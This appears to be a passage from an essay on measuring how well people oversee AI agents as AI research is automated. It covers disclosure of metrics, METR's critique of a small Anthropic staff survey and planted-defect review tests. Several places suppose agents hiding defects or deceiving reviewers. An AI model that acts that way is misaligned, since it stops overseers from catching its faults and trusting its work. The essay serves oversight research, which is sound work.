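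Partial versions of several oversight metrics are public. Companies report misalignment tests in the documents they release with new models, and have described individual incidents. Anthropic publishes figures for its monitoring of agents, and its index of how much research Claude leads gives some indication of AI's role in decisions. For defects, the nearest public figure is probably Anthropic's estimate that automated review would have found roughly one in three of the bugs that led to earlier claude.ai incidents. That analysis covered only bugs that had already caused incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how many defects remain unnoticed. Much less is public about how researchers divide their time, what agents may do without approval, or how defects vary with the amount of review. In the post accompanying their metrics, Chan and colleagues complained that there was little data on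 how automation affects oversight, and that is still largely true.

Tests that might give early warning are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. AISI warns that faster AI research could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. If that happens, people will have the least evidence about the gap when it is most likely to be changing.

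*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 CSET workshop, calls the information companies release voluntarily "patchy". It gives three reasons. Companies have little incentive to spend money collecting the information, some of it would help competitors, and companies may choose what to release with investors in mind. New laws in California and the European Union have done little to supply what is missing, because they don't focus on indicators of research automation.

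Compulsory disclosure could have drawbacks. Workshop participants who had worked in government said that companies were willing to share a good deal with officials informally. A strict legal duty might give company lawyers more say over what staff pass on, and a fixed list of indicators could soon be out of date. Governments could instead receive detailed figures in confidence, while the public gets a general summary. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that companies confidentially report subversion incidents and AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and that governments might combine the figures across the industry. This would protect trade secrets, but an industry average could hide one company whose oversight was failing.

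Outsiders would also need a way to check the figures. A company that fears regulation has a reason to understate how much it has automated, and one that wants to impress investors has a reason to overstate it. Even honest companies may define a defect, an incident or a human review differently. If one company counted a quick glance as a review and another counted only a two-day audit, the first would appear to review more of its work.

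### Surveys as evidence

Companies often resort to asking their staff. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that relied on a survey of 16 employees. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

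The small sample matters more than the miscounted answer. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 employees at random and all of them had said that the model could not do some part of their work, up to about 17% of staff could have disagreed without it being surprising that the sample included none of them. With 15 answers, the figure would be 18%. A survey this small could easily miss a few well-placed researchers who had already handed over most of their work, and they might be the most important people to hear from.

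METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are good evidence, but the absence of public reports is weaker, at least for AI research, because the companies that would be first to know also decide what becomes public.

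METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options, different framing and more early-warning indicators. Questions about specific events would probably help too. Engineers can easily give a reassuring answer to "How well do you oversee your agents?", but they can check how many of yesterday's changes they read in full and whether they could explain the last one they approved.

Better survey answers would still need interpretation. In Anthropic's spring survey, research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research guessed that about fivefold would be enough if the figure meant staff working faster. Surveying thousands of people would not have settled this disagreement, because the two organizations differed over what the answers implied.

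### Why new data may not settle the dispute

The experts at CSET's workshop had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Toner and colleagues describe one group that expected rapid progress towards extremely advanced AI, and another that expected progress to be slower and level off, with people remaining essential. Each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. In 2025, for instance, models were still bad at using a mouse and keyboard, which some participants might see as a sign of limited intelligence and others as a software problem that would soon disappear. When AI automated more tasks, one group could see the start of an acceleration, and the other could reply that those tasks had been unusually easy to define and check.

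Arguments about oversight can also be made to fit any result. If a company finds few serious defects, people who expect a widening gap can say the agents have become better at hiding them. If it finds many, people who expect a narrowing gap can say its tools are working and the next model will make fewer mistakes. Either reply may be right in a particular case, but people who always have one ready are no longer learning from the data.

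Planted defects measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, and deep review by independent experts estimates how many exist. A falling catch rate on planted defects would make it harder to argue that review is improving. If the independent experts can't find unnoticed faults either, it is harder to argue that such faults exist. They could still exist if the agents are deceiving everyone, so the study can't refute the most pessimistic view. It can show that this view depends on deliberate deception rather than ordinary errors.

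Before a new model takes over much of a company's research, those who expect the gap to widen and those who expect it to narrow could also write down how many serious defects they expect reviewers to miss, how often they expect reviewers to catch planted ones, and what result would change their minds. This would take almost no effort and make it harder to reinterpret a bad result afterwards.

Evidence may still arrive late for the most important decisions. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks from engineering through experiments and new ideas to strategy and leadership. There may be little data about AI doing the highest-level tasks until shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly it advances through the lower levels. A company could apply this to oversight by measuring how well its staff now catch errors planted in agents' code and experiments, and by requiring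 good results before letting agents decide what to research.
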